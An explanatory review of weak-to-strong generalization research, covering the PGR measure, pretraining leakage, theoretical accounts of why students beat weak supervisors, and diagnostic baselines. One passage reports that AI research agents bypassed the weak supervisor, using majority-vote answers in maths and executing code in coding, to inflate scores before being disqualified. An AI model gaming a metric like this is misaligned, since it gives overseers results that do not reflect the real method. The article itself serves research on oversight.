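# Weak-to-strong gains: telling elicited pretrained knowledge from generalization beyond the supervisor

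## Why a student that beats its teacher needs explaining

When researchers train a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one, the capable model often ends up more accurate than the model that produced the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gave this finding its name and introduced the standard experiment for studying it. The paper addressed a problem that lay mostly in the future. Developers steer AI systems largely by having people rate the systems' outputs, and people can rate only what they can judge. If a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer could reliably say whether the code was safe to run. Burns and colleagues could not test people supervising a system far more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman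 system.

The experiment relies on the two stages in which developers usually build a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up facts and skills along the way. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular job. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Developers keep some examples out of fine-tuning as a test set, and measure the share that the model gets right. These test examples may still have appeared in pretraining, which happened earlier and covered far more text than anyone has read. That possibility causes much of the difficulty in interpreting weak-to-strong results.

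A "true" label in this experiment is whatever the makers of the dataset recorded. For SciQ, one of the datasets used, Welbl, Liu and Gardner paid online workers to write 13,679 science questions from passages in 28 openly licensed textbooks (*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, 2017). One question asks for the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay and offers alpha, beta, gamma and "zeta" decay; the recorded answer is alpha. Burns and colleagues turned such questions into yes-or-no items, each with one proposed answer, so "alpha decay" is labeled 1 and "gamma decay" would be labeled 0. Skin stops alpha particles, but a source that someone inhales or swallows does serious damage, so a model that took this into account could be marked wrong.

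### The experiment and its measure

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the true labels, then kept its predictions on the second half as weak labels. These labels were probabilities, so the supervisor might give the correct answer, "alpha decay", only a 0.3 chance of being right and pass that mistake on. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half with only the weak labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. That copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, which they took to correspond, intuitively, to everything the strong model knows about the task. They scored all three models against true labels on the same test set.

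The student's accuracy minus the supervisor's accuracy is the weak-to-strong gain. To compare gains across tasks, Burns and colleagues divided the gain by the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling, and called the result the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 85%. The student recovers 12 points of the 25-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 12/25, or 48%. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 100% if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it falls below its supervisor. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 83% and a ceiling at 85%, a one-point error in the student's measured accuracy moves PGR by 50 percentage points.

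A positive PGR is odd because fine-tuning penalizes the student for departing from the weak labels. A student that met this objective perfectly would reproduce its supervisor's mistakes, and its PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues expected that outcome from plain training on unlimited data, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's announcement of the work, acknowledged that one would naively expect the student to copy its supervisor's errors. On yes-or-no items, the student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it and being right more often than wrong when it does, but the weak labels don't mark the items on which it should disagree. If the student in the example above disagreed with its supervisor on 20% of the test items, it would have to be right on 16% of the items and wrong on 4%.

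The training runs also show the student tending to imitate its supervisor. When the student was far larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true answers often rose and then began to fall before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. A supervisor without true labels can't find that point, so the figure measures the damage done by imitation but doesn't offer a usable remedy.

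### Results since 2023

The original experiments by Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they were far larger than very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than 50%.

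Results were less consistent on chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the previous model, helped in chess but did little elsewhere.

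Burns and colleagues got their worst results on reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot, so this task was the closest to the supervision problem that motivated the work. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when it was not much larger than its teacher. Fine-tuning the student beforehand on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

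The largest improvement on language tasks came from adding a confidence loss to the training objective. The usual loss penalizes the student for departing from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second penalty for departing from the student's current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no. For the largest students, this second penalty carries up to three quarters of the weight, so a confident student can keep its answer when the weak label contradicts it. At that weight, if the weak label is 0.3 and the student's prediction rounds to 1, the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which moves it from "probably no" to "probably yes". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

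The size of that jump is a clue to where the gain comes from, because the confidence loss adds almost no outside information about the answers. The only such information is the rounding cutoff, which Burns and colleagues set so that half of each batch counted as "yes", matching how they had balanced the datasets. The additional accuracy must therefore have come mostly from what the student had already learned, either in pretraining or from the weak labels, though the result does not distinguish between these two sources.

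EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with models whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, supervised Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many. The group used 25 datasets, covering the original language tasks and a few additions. It replaced accuracy with a ranking score, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. On four datasets all the models scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 of the others, so the basic effect does not depend on anything specific to OpenAI's models or code.

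The confidence loss did less well. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a significance test gave p = .135, which is weak evidence for a real average effect. This is largely consistent with the original results, which also showed little benefit at these model sizes. EleutherAI tried several other modifications, such as retraining a fresh student on the first student's labels and dropping training examples that looked mislabelled, but none helped consistently. The group suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. The failed modifications are only weak evidence for this. If it is right, the remaining gap to the ceiling would come from training on the true labels, and the ceiling would overstate the model's pretrained knowledge.

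More recent work has improved on the 2023 figures. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked as research agents to raise PGR. The task was again predicting human preferences between chatbot replies, with small open models as supervisor and student. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 23% after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods, while the agents reached 97% after five days. The agents' best method also worked well in mathematics (94%) and less well in coding (47%), but it gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system.

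*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account of the same experiment and describes two ways agents bypassed the supervisor. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, and used that in place of the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Had they counted, they would have produced a high PGR that would not have come from the weak labels or the strong model's abilities. PGR measures how much of the gap has closed, so a high value does not show how it was closed.

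The student beats its teacher only under some conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors when the data it meets in use differ in kind from its training data. Pretraining also appears to matter. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of partly trained models and saw gains only after enough pretraining. This rules out the weak labels as the sole source of the gain, but leaves open whether pretraining contributes general skill or the answers themselves.

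### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues raised this problem themselves and called it "pretraining leakage". Their models had trained largely on text written by people, which was likely to include examples of people doing the tested tasks competently, perhaps in forum discussions or in slightly different wording. If so, the strong student had already seen human-level performance, and a weak supervisor might need to do very little to bring it out. They warned that this could make their results too optimistic, although they also found a gain in a small image-classification experiment where the student had seen no labels in pretraining.

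Their example was SciQ. They thought it "highly likely" that similar science questions were in the pretraining data in some form. In the conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) kept the warning but wrote only "likely". The way Welbl and colleagues built the dataset makes the suspicion easy to understand. Their workers wrote each question so that a given paragraph would answer it, and the paragraphs came from textbooks in free online collections. The paragraph behind the radioactive-decay question states, in almost the same words as the question, that alpha decay is the least dangerous kind. A model that was trained on that page had already been shown the answer before any supervisor labelled the question, even if SciQ itself was not in its pretraining data.

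Leakage is therefore broader than contamination, which means that the test items themselves appear in the training data, word for word or in an equivalent form. For example, GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games between players rated 1800 or higher. Those records contain the moves people played, which are not always the best ones, while the answer to a puzzle is the best move. So the student had seen plenty of competent chess, but not necessarily any of the puzzles.

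Leakage could explain the pattern in the original results, but so could other differences between the tasks. PGR was highest on the language tasks, many of which resemble material that is common on the web, and lowest on reward modelling, for which OpenAI used its own unpublished ratings. Burns and colleagues conjectured that pretrained models may not represent the comparison of two replies prominently, which would lower PGR on reward modelling whether or not the ratings had leaked. The later experiment also fits the leakage explanation. Wen and colleagues took care that memorized pretraining text would not be enough to solve their tasks, and most of the established methods recovered only about 20% of the gap. But they also used different tasks and much smaller models, either of which could explain the low recovery.

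### Recall, elicitation and learning from the labels

Suppose the weak supervisor marks "alpha decay" as wrong and the student, after training on thousands of the supervisor's labels, marks it as right. The student may be recalling the answer because the textbook sentence, or the question itself, was in its pretraining data. In that case, training on the weak labels showed it the format of the task, and perhaps that the task was about correctness, but did not supply the answer.

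The student may instead never have seen the sentence, but have learnt enough about radiation and living tissue in pretraining to work out the answer. By default, a pretrained model continues text and does not judge science questions, so this ability might not show until training brings it out. Bringing out an ability a model already has is called elicitation. An ability that formed in pretraining but does not show by default is called a latent capability, and the model may never have seen anyone demonstrate it.

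The student may instead have learnt something from the weak labels that neither it nor the supervisor knew before. This is easier to picture with an artificial task than with a school science question. Suppose someone invents a rule for sorting strings of letters, and the supervisor applies it correctly 80% of the time, making mistakes at random. A student that works out the rule from those labels will correctly sort many of the strings that the supervisor got wrong. It cannot have recalled the rule, because the rule did not exist during pretraining. Pretraining may still have helped by making the student quicker to find rules in general, so the boundary between elicitation and new learning is less sharp than the example suggests.

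A single experiment can contain all three, in proportions that vary across test items. A correct answer counts the same toward test accuracy whichever of them produced it.

Burns and colleagues argued that the supervisor need not teach the strong model anything new and has only to "elicit what the strong model already knows", and OpenAI likewise described the goal as eliciting "latent knowledge". They hoped that a model able to write intricate code would also have some internal sense of whether the code did what the user wanted, and that imperfect human labels would be enough to elicit it. Critics sometimes object that weak-to-strong training "only" elicits what the strong model already had, but this is what Burns and colleagues wanted it to do.

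Whether elicitation is a disappointing explanation depends on how the model acquired the ability. If the pretraining text contained many human demonstrations of it, a successful experiment shows that weak labels can elicit a kind of human performance the model had already observed. Supervisors of a superhuman system would need more than that, because no human text demonstrates superhuman judgement, and Burns and colleagues expected undemonstrated abilities to be harder to elicit. If the ability formed in pretraining without any demonstration, the same gain in accuracy is close to the result they were hoping for.

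## Four explanations of the gain and what each predicts

In the earlier example, the student was right and its supervisor wrong on 16% of the items, and the reverse held on 4%, for a gain of 12 points. Recall, elicitation and error correction are all ways the student could get the 16% right. A fourth explanation, complementary knowledge, concerns the 4%. The supervisor may be right about things that the strong model tends to get wrong, and if the student learns these from the labels, there are fewer items that only the supervisor gets right.

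### Recall

A student that stored the answers in pretraining still has to learn from the weak labels that the task calls for them. Before fine-tuning, it has little evidence of what "yes" and "no" mean in this task. They might indicate whether the proposed answer is true, whether it is long, or whether it sounds like a textbook. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the items. If the stored answers are correct, they match the weak labels 70% of the time, whereas length or style might match them only slightly more than half the time. Training can therefore lower the loss quickly by tying the output to the stored answers. To copy the supervisor's mistakes too, the student would have to learn whatever pattern they follow or memorize them one at a time, and either may take longer. If training ends before that, the student gives the stored answer even where the weak label contradicted it.

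Recall requires no skill beyond memory, and it is a plausible explanation for the gain on SciQ, whose questions come from textbooks. It would also explain why the confidence loss helped the largest students most, since larger models tend to memorize more of their training text. But recall is unlikely to account for every gain. In reward modelling, the student recovered a little of the gap even though it had probably not memorized OpenAI's unpublished ratings.

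### Elicitation

The same process works if the student computes the answers instead of looking them up, since training can tie its output to computed answers just as well. Several theorists have proved versions of this idea, and each proof has to assume something about what the model learned in pretraining.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts", different ways of responding that it learned in pretraining. Each concept k has a weight αₖ, the share of the time that the model responds in that way by default. The task calls for one concept, k*. The supervisor responds according to k*, but with either extra random noise or a consistent distortion. The student has to infer from the weak labels which of its concepts is k*, and can then respond according to its own, undistorted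 version.

The running example is a pirate persona. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the supervisor, a small model called Falcon-7B, replied in pirate talk that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5 was then given the same question, with other weakly labelled examples in its prompt, and replied in pirate talk that it was Paul Newman, which is correct. GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style from the weak labels, but the fact came from its pretraining.

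For the mathematics they take each concept to be a linear function. The influence of a wrong concept k then shrinks with the number n of weak examples in the prompt, roughly as

(αₖ / αₖ*) × e^(−ρn)

where ρ is larger for better supervisors. If the right concept was ten times rarer in pretraining, the student needs only a fixed number of extra examples to make up for it. If the right concept had no weight at all, no number of examples would be enough. The proof thus assumes that the student can already do the whole task and lacks only the cue to do it.

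Somerstep and colleagues call this method refinement, because they then fine-tune the student on the improved answers. In their model, plain fine-tuning on the original weak labels does worse. They prove that if the supervisor's distortion is consistent, the error of a student fine-tuned this way stays above a fixed level however many labels it is trained on. The student may still beat its supervisor, as Burns and colleagues found, but this result limits the gain. In Somerstep and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning on weak labels failed to improve GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics and often made it much worse, while refined labels improved it. With GPT-4o-mini, refined labels helped only a little.

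Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student has only part of what the task needs. They give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes logical reasoning, which is hard to acquire but useful everywhere, and also vocabulary and grammar, which are easier to acquire but useful only for that language. In their model, the true answer is the sum of two functions, and each depends on a single direction in the space of inputs:

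y = σₑ(βₑ · x) + σₕ(βₕ · x)

The easy function σₑ has a linear part, so one step of gradient descent moves a network's weights towards the function's direction βₑ. The hard function σₕ has no linear part, and one step doesn't find its direction βₕ. The supervisor starts from random weights, takes one step on true labels and learns only the easy direction. The student's starting weights already contain the hard direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that one step on the supervisor's labels also gives the student the easy direction, without erasing the hard one.

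The proof depends heavily on the assumption that pretraining gave the student the hard skill before the experiment began. It also doesn't cover longer training, which the researchers warn could make the student forget that skill. The proof adds to the account by Somerstep and colleagues by showing that the student can learn part of the task from its supervisor while pretraining supplies the rest.

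Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less about the task to be learned. Their student starts without the direction that matters for the target task. Pretraining has only narrowed it down to an s-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The supervisor is a small network that has specialized in the target task and has nearly found the direction. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely inside the subspace, gets the supervisor's rating of each, and adjusts its weights over many steps. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the direction in a number of steps that grows roughly as s^(3/2) and hardly depends on d. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the relevant neurons that started close enough to the right direction reached an alignment of about 0.95 with it (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps.

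This comes close to learning something new from the labels, because the student had only a region to search and the labels picked out the direction within it. But the student's guaranteed alignment is no better than the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it also keeps the abilities on other tasks that the specialized supervisor lacks. Their theorem explains how weak labels can bring out a feature, but not how a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the supervisor's own task, which is what the weak-to-strong gain measures.

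None of these proofs separates elicitation from recall. For example, one of the concepts in Somerstep and colleagues' mixture could be "give the answer the textbook gave", and the mathematics would be the same whether the model had memorized the answers or could derive them.

### Error correction

Under both recall and elicitation, the student has the right answers, or the means of finding them, before it sees a weak label. Error correction can work even if the student has neither. For example, suppose an invented task is to label a string of letters "yes" if it begins with a vowel and "no" otherwise. There are 1,000 strings, 100 starting with each of the five vowels and 100 with each of five consonants. The supervisor labels 80% of them correctly.

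Suppose first that the supervisor's errors are random, so that about 20 of the 100 labels for each initial letter are wrong. A student that can give only one answer per initial letter fits the labels best by following the majority. The majority is right for every letter, so the student sorts all 1,000 strings correctly and gains 20 points.

Now suppose the supervisor treats O and U as consonants. It mislabels those 200 strings and gets the other 800 right, which is again 80%. The same student sees 100 "no" labels for O and 100 for U, learns to label both "no", and does no better than the supervisor. More labels from this supervisor would not help, because they would repeat the same mistake.

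A systematic error does not always survive, though. A student trained on the same labels might be able to tell vowels from consonants but not one vowel from another. Among the strings that begin with a vowel, 300 are labeled "yes" and 200 "no", so this student labels them all "yes" and gets everything right. It can't reproduce the supervisor's mistake because it can't tell the vowels apart. But being unable to make fine distinctions is not enough. A student that can tell only whether a string has an even or odd number of letters, which has nothing to do with the rule, gets mostly "no" labels in both groups and labels everything "no".

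| Supervisor's errors | What the student can tell apart | Disagreement with supervisor | Student's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Each initial letter | 20% | 100% | +20 points |
| All O and U strings | Each initial letter | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| All O and U strings | Vowels and consonants | 20% | 100% | +20 points |
| All O and U strings | Even and odd lengths | 30% | 50% | −30 points |

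In every case but the last, the gain equals the disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general result of this kind for tasks where the answer is a number and error means the average squared difference. They call the student's error on the weak labels its misfit, and show that

student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

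The proof treats each possible labelling of the data as a point in space. Training picks the point nearest to the supervisor's labels from the set that the student can express. If that set is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members, and the truth lies inside it, then the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For example, the student that sees only vowels and consonants would, under squared error, predict 0.6 for every vowel string and 0 for every consonant string. The supervisor's error is 0.20, which is the sum of the misfit, 0.12, and the student's error, 0.08.

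The theorem assumes that pretraining gave the student a representation of the inputs from which a simple function can produce the true answers. The student that sees only string length violates this assumption, which is how it can disagree so much with its supervisor and be less accurate as a result. Charikar and colleagues also cover students that can only approximate the true answers, with an extra error term. So the result requires good features from pretraining, but not the answers themselves.

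It leaves open why a capable student would be unable to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a reason. They point out that a model's mistakes are not random noise, since the same input always gets the same label, and that standard theories of learning from noisy labels therefore do not apply. Their own theory relies on a condition they call expansion: mislabelled items must have many correctly labelled neighbours, where a neighbour might be a paraphrase. If the student usually treats neighbours alike, it can reproduce a mistake only by also getting many of the neighbours wrong, and the training loss penalizes that. Leaving aside items where the student treats neighbours differently, they show under further conditions that

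student's true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate and c measures the expansion. With little expansion the bound is no use. With strong expansion it can fall well below α.

They tested this on film reviews, with a crude supervisor that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. This rule would mislabel a glowing review that mentions a horrible villain. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors. On negative reviews, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five runs. On positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student did no better, with 35% in its worst run. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the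 positive ones, so the theory predicted which class would improve. A student that only counted words could have put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and copied the rule exactly. In this experiment, pretraining determined which reviews the student treated as similar, and those similarities determined which mistakes it corrected.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses no pretraining. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so neither has learned features. The student is much wider than the supervisor. It starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs, with early stopping.

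This works because such a network learns some patterns much faster than others. After training time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the supervisor's output, where ψ is large for broad, smooth patterns and small for intricate ones. If the true answer is a pattern with ψ = 1, then by t = 5 the student has learned more than 99% of it. If the supervisor's errors lie in patterns with ψ = 0.01, the student has learned only about 5% of those. With unlimited training, the student would learn the errors too and match its supervisor.

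In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) worked out how large the gain can be. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can at best fall to about the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001. They show that the student can reach this limit when the true answer is made of patterns of a single complexity, assuming the random features behave statistically like Gaussian ones. When the answer mixes several complexities, the student can fall short of the limit because each part needs training to stop at a different time.

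A student can improve on its supervisor without being larger. Moniri and Hassani also study two linear models in which the supervisor has fitted some of the noise in its training data because its penalty on large weights was too weak. A student with a suitable penalty can reduce that noise. If the supervisor already used the best penalty or a stronger one, the student can't improve on it this way. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) combines such penalties with wide random-feature networks and shows that training on weak labels can make error fall at a faster rate as scale increases.

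A student without pretraining can also learn features that its supervisor could not learn. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove this for simplified images made of patches. Some patches carry an easy signal of the correct class, others a hard signal, and others only noise. The hard signal comes in two opposite forms that cancel out in a linear model, so the linear supervisor never learns it and guesses at random on images where it is the only signal. The supervisor correctly labels images that contain both signals using the easy one, so the hard signal is paired with the correct label too. The student, a nonlinear network that starts from random weights, can learn the hard signal from these images and then recognize it where it appears alone.

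In their simulation, 40% of the images had only easy signals, 30% had both and 30% had only hard ones. The supervisor was right on nearly all of the images with an easy signal and on half of the rest, or 85% overall. About three quarters of the images with a hard signal therefore had correct labels, which is enough to learn from. With 75 training images, the student fitted the weak labels perfectly and stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000 it did better than its supervisor, and with 20,000 it became almost perfect early on and then declined as training continued. Oh and colleagues found a much smaller effect with real images of handwritten digits, some darkened to make them hard. The supervisor scored about 86% and the student at best about 88%, with a spread of one to three points between runs.

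### Complementary knowledge

Complementary knowledge is what the weak supervisor gets right but the strong model gets wrong, even when well trained. A small model trained on true labels may have learned something specific to the task, such as a convention the question writers followed. Its labels apply that convention consistently, so the student can learn it and still rely on what it already knew for other items, combining the strengths of both models.

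Moniri and Hassani come closest to proving this, since their supervisor passes on vocabulary and grammar to a student that can already reason. But their student could presumably have learned the grammar from true labels as well. In the strict sense, complementary knowledge includes only what the strong model would still get wrong after training on true labels. A student that picked up enough such knowledge and lost little elsewhere could therefore outperform the strong ceiling, with a PGR above 100%.

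Complementary knowledge can't produce a gain by itself, because a student that learned only what its supervisor knew would at best match it. The student needs some other source of correct answers, and complementary knowledge then determines how many of the supervisor's correct answers it loses. If the student in the opening example had learned none of its supervisor's special knowledge and had lost 10% of the items instead of 4%, the gain would have been 6 points instead of 12. How much of the gain in real models depends on this has to be measured.

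### What the proofs leave open

The proofs by Medvedev and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues show that a student can beat its supervisor without any pretrained knowledge, so a gain alone is not evidence that the student had already seen the answers or formed the ability. Even these students learn some patterns more readily than others because of their architecture and training method. They can correct the supervisor's errors because the truth happens to be a pattern they learn readily.

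The proofs do not show which mechanism acts in language models. Each one gives conditions under which a gain occurs, and a large pretrained model could meet several at once. Most of the networks in the proofs have one or two layers, and most of the inputs are random vectors. Yao and colleagues found that gains appeared only after enough pretraining, which makes it less likely that error correction in language models works independently of pretraining. Their finding is still compatible with error correction that depends on pretrained features, as in the film reviews.

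The patterns that the theories explain also fit more than one mechanism. Burns and colleagues observed that gains rise with the student's disagreement with its supervisor, and Charikar and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation. But a student that recalled every answer would disagree with its supervisor exactly where the supervisor was wrong, so its gain would also equal its disagreement. The benefit of early stopping fits several mechanisms too, because too much training on weak labels can overwrite stored answers, elicited abilities and corrections of the supervisor's errors.

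### Where the predictions differ

The explanations make different predictions when an experimenter changes what the student can draw on. If the items are new but the subject is familiar, the student can't rely on recall but still has the relevant ability. If the task uses an invented rule, the student also lacks the specific ability and has only general skill and the information in the labels. The predictions for less pretraining assume that the supervisor and the student's size stay the same.

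A useless supervisor's labels carry no information about the truth, so error correction has no signal to use. In the setting of Oliveira and Paquette, a supervisor with an error of 1 leaves the student with an error of at least 1. That limit applies to students that start from zero, so a student that begins with stored answers or a working ability could still do better than chance. This test requires labels with no information at all, because a student that does well on nearly random labels may have extracted a faint signal from them. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* describes a setting in which the supervisor's labels approach random guessing and the student can still generalize.

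When the supervisor's errors are systematic, the prediction under elicitation depends on the training method. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, consistently distorted labels still indicate the right concept. Refinement recovers that concept, while plain fine-tuning also learns part of the distortion.

| Change to the experiment | If the gain comes from recall | If it comes from elicitation | If it comes from error correction | The part due to complementary knowledge |
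|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless supervisor | Some remains if the task format is enough to call up stored answers | Some remains if the task format is enough to bring out the ability | Disappears | Disappears |
| Unseen items, familiar subject | Disappears | Changes little | Changes little | Changes little |
| Unseen rule | Disappears | Mostly disappears; general skill at finding rules may still help | Remains if the student can express the rule but not the errors | Remains only if the supervisor has learned part of the rule and the student has another source of correct answers |
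| Less pretraining | Falls as the student stores fewer items | Falls, perhaps suddenly, once the student no longer forms the ability | Remains if the architecture favours the rule; falls if the student needs pretrained features | The supervisor has more to add, but the student has less to combine it with |
| Systematic instead of random label errors | Changes little if training is short | Changes little if the labels still point to the right ability; plain fine-tuning may copy some errors | Falls, to zero if the student can express the errors | Changes little, though the student may learn the errors along with the knowledge |

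## Baselines and a breakdown of the student's errors

Before testing these predictions, an investigator should measure how well the strong model does on the task without weak supervision. If it already matches the trained student when prompted with the questions, the student beats its supervisor because the strong model was better from the start, and the weak labels added little.

The comparisons differ in how much they change the model. Zero-shot prompting asks the model the question with no examples, and few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples to the prompt. Neither changes the model's weights. A linear probe also leaves the weights unchanged, but trains a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads an item. Fine-tuning changes the weights. Every method except zero-shot prompting can use either true or weak labels.

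| Comparison | If it scores close to the student | If it scores far below the student |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | The strong model could already do the task | The model lacks the ability, or the prompt fails to bring it out |
| Few-shot, true labels | A few correct examples are enough to bring the ability out | The model needs more training to use the ability, or has to learn it |
| Few-shot, weak labels | A rough indication of the task is enough | Wrong labels in the prompt mislead the model, or it needs many more of them |
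| Probe, true labels | The activations already contain the answers in a simple form | The activations lack the answers, or hold them in a more complicated form |
| Probe, weak labels | Weak labels are enough to locate those answers | The probe copies the supervisor's errors, or fine-tuning does more than read out existing features |

The strong ceiling is the strong model's performance after full training on true labels. If few-shot prompting comes close to the ceiling, the model learned little from the true labels, and the ceiling is a fair measure of its pretrained knowledge. None of these comparisons separates recall from elicitation, because the model can produce a memorized answer in all of them.

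### Prompting

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks. Zero-shot and five-shot prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply in the largest models. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. Five yes-or-no labels hold at most five bits of information, so they can hardly have taught a model science or reading comprehension. They could show the model what the task was, but the rest of its accuracy must have come from pretraining. For smaller models, the ceiling set by fine-tuning on true labels is harder to interpret, because that fine-tuning beat prompting and may have taught part of the task.

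Five examples with weak labels helped less than five correct ones. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, all five labels will be right in only about 17% of prompts. Even so, for the largest students, prompting with five weak labels did about as well as or better than plain fine-tuning on the full weakly labelled training set. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better. Five labels are too few for random mistakes to average out, so error correction can't explain much of the prompting result. It could still contribute to fine-tuning, which may reach a similar accuracy through a different mechanism.

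Burns and colleagues suspected that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, but they left testing this to later work. A prompted model continues text, and it is likely to do well if its pretraining data contained many similar questions followed by correct answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until some internal feature controls the output, which could work even if nobody had ever written the task down. If they are right, prompting should lose more accuracy than fine-tuning on tasks the model can't have seen in pretraining. High few-shot accuracy is therefore good evidence that the gain draws on pretraining, but it doesn't show whether the model saw the answers there or learned to work them out.

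### Probes

A probe depends much less on the wording of a prompt. Burns and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the strong model's last-layer activations. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels scored 72%, and fine-tuning on true labels scored 82%. Both methods did worse with weak labels. Since guessing would score about 50%, the 72% shows that the untuned model already held a good deal of relevant information in a simple form. Some of the probe's accuracy may instead come from its training, because it had many true labels from which to learn how to combine the activations.

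They then fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels, froze it, and fitted a new probe with true labels. This probe scored 78%, 6 points above the first probe and 4 below full fine-tuning. It was also clearly more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. So training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the student still answered some of the questions wrong.

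Elicitation and error correction both fit this result well. Fine-tuning could have made a feature from pretraining more prominent while also teaching the student to copy some of the supervisor's mistakes in its output. But a student that had learned the consistent pattern in the weak labels would also represent that pattern internally. Fine-tuning on shuffled labels before fitting the probe would show whether the content of the weak labels mattered, or whether any training on these questions would have had the same effect.

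The 78% is useful only for diagnosis, because someone with just the weak labels can't fit that probe. EleutherAI tried several probe-based methods in its replication and got generally negative results.

### Sorting the test items into four groups

Two students with the same accuracy can get different items right, and which items they get right is better evidence of where the gain came from. Burns and colleagues compared each student's answers with its supervisor's and found that the two often agreed on more items than the supervisor got right, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the items and the student agrees with it on 80%, they share a mistake on at least 10%.

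Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Recall and elicitation both predict this, since larger models have stored more knowledge and can do more. The result is harder to explain with the simplest version of error correction, in which the student avoids its supervisor's mistakes because it can't fit them.

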